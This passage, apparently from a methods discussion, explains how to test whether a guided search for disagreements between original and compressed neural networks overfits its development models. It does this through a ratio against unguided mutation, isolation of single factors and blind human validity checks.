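3. Run unguided mutation under the same conditions, with the same number of model runs, and let it accumulate mutations as the guided search does.
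4. Save every error or disagreement, including those that don't raise the score.
5. Have people judge a random sample from each method without knowing which method produced it.

Researchers can summarize the result as a ratio:

R = valid findings with the score / valid findings with unguided mutation.

If R is 1.40 on the development group and 1.10 on the rest, three-quarters of the score's advantage depends on the development group. If R is 1 or below on the rest, the score has no demonstrated value outside the development group.

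A single test on entirely new models and datasets can detect overfitting, but researchers have to change one thing at a time, as far as they can, to find the cause.

| What changes | What stays the same | What a fall in R suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Network design or compression method | Dataset, settings and operators | Dependence on the models |
| Dataset | Design, compression method, settings and operators | Dependence on the dataset |
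| Operators | Models, dataset and settings | Dependence on the operators |
| Settings, within a reasonable range | Models, dataset and operators | Dependence on tuning |

The dataset is the hardest of these to isolate, because changing it means retraining the network, which produces a different model. Keeping the same design helps, and training several copies from different random starting weights shows how much R varies by chance. Tambon and colleagues, for example, trained ten copies of each design.

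The number of models and datasets matters more than the number of seeds for judging whether a score overfits. Five hundred seeds give a precise result for one pair of models, but only for that pair. DFLARE's evaluation is fairly strong on models, with 21 pairs, but weak on datasets, with three image collections. Results differ greatly between those collections, which suggests that a fourth could easily give different results again.

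The human check can reverse the result. Suppose a guided search finds 1,000 disagreements and an unguided one finds 800 with the same number of model runs. If people judge 60% of the guided images and 90% of the unguided ones to be valid, the guided search has 600 valid findings and the unguided search has 720. R is then 0.83, whereas the raw counts would give 1.25. Checking a random sample of 200 images from each method would be enough to detect a difference in validity that large, since each estimate would have a margin of error of at most about seven percentage points.
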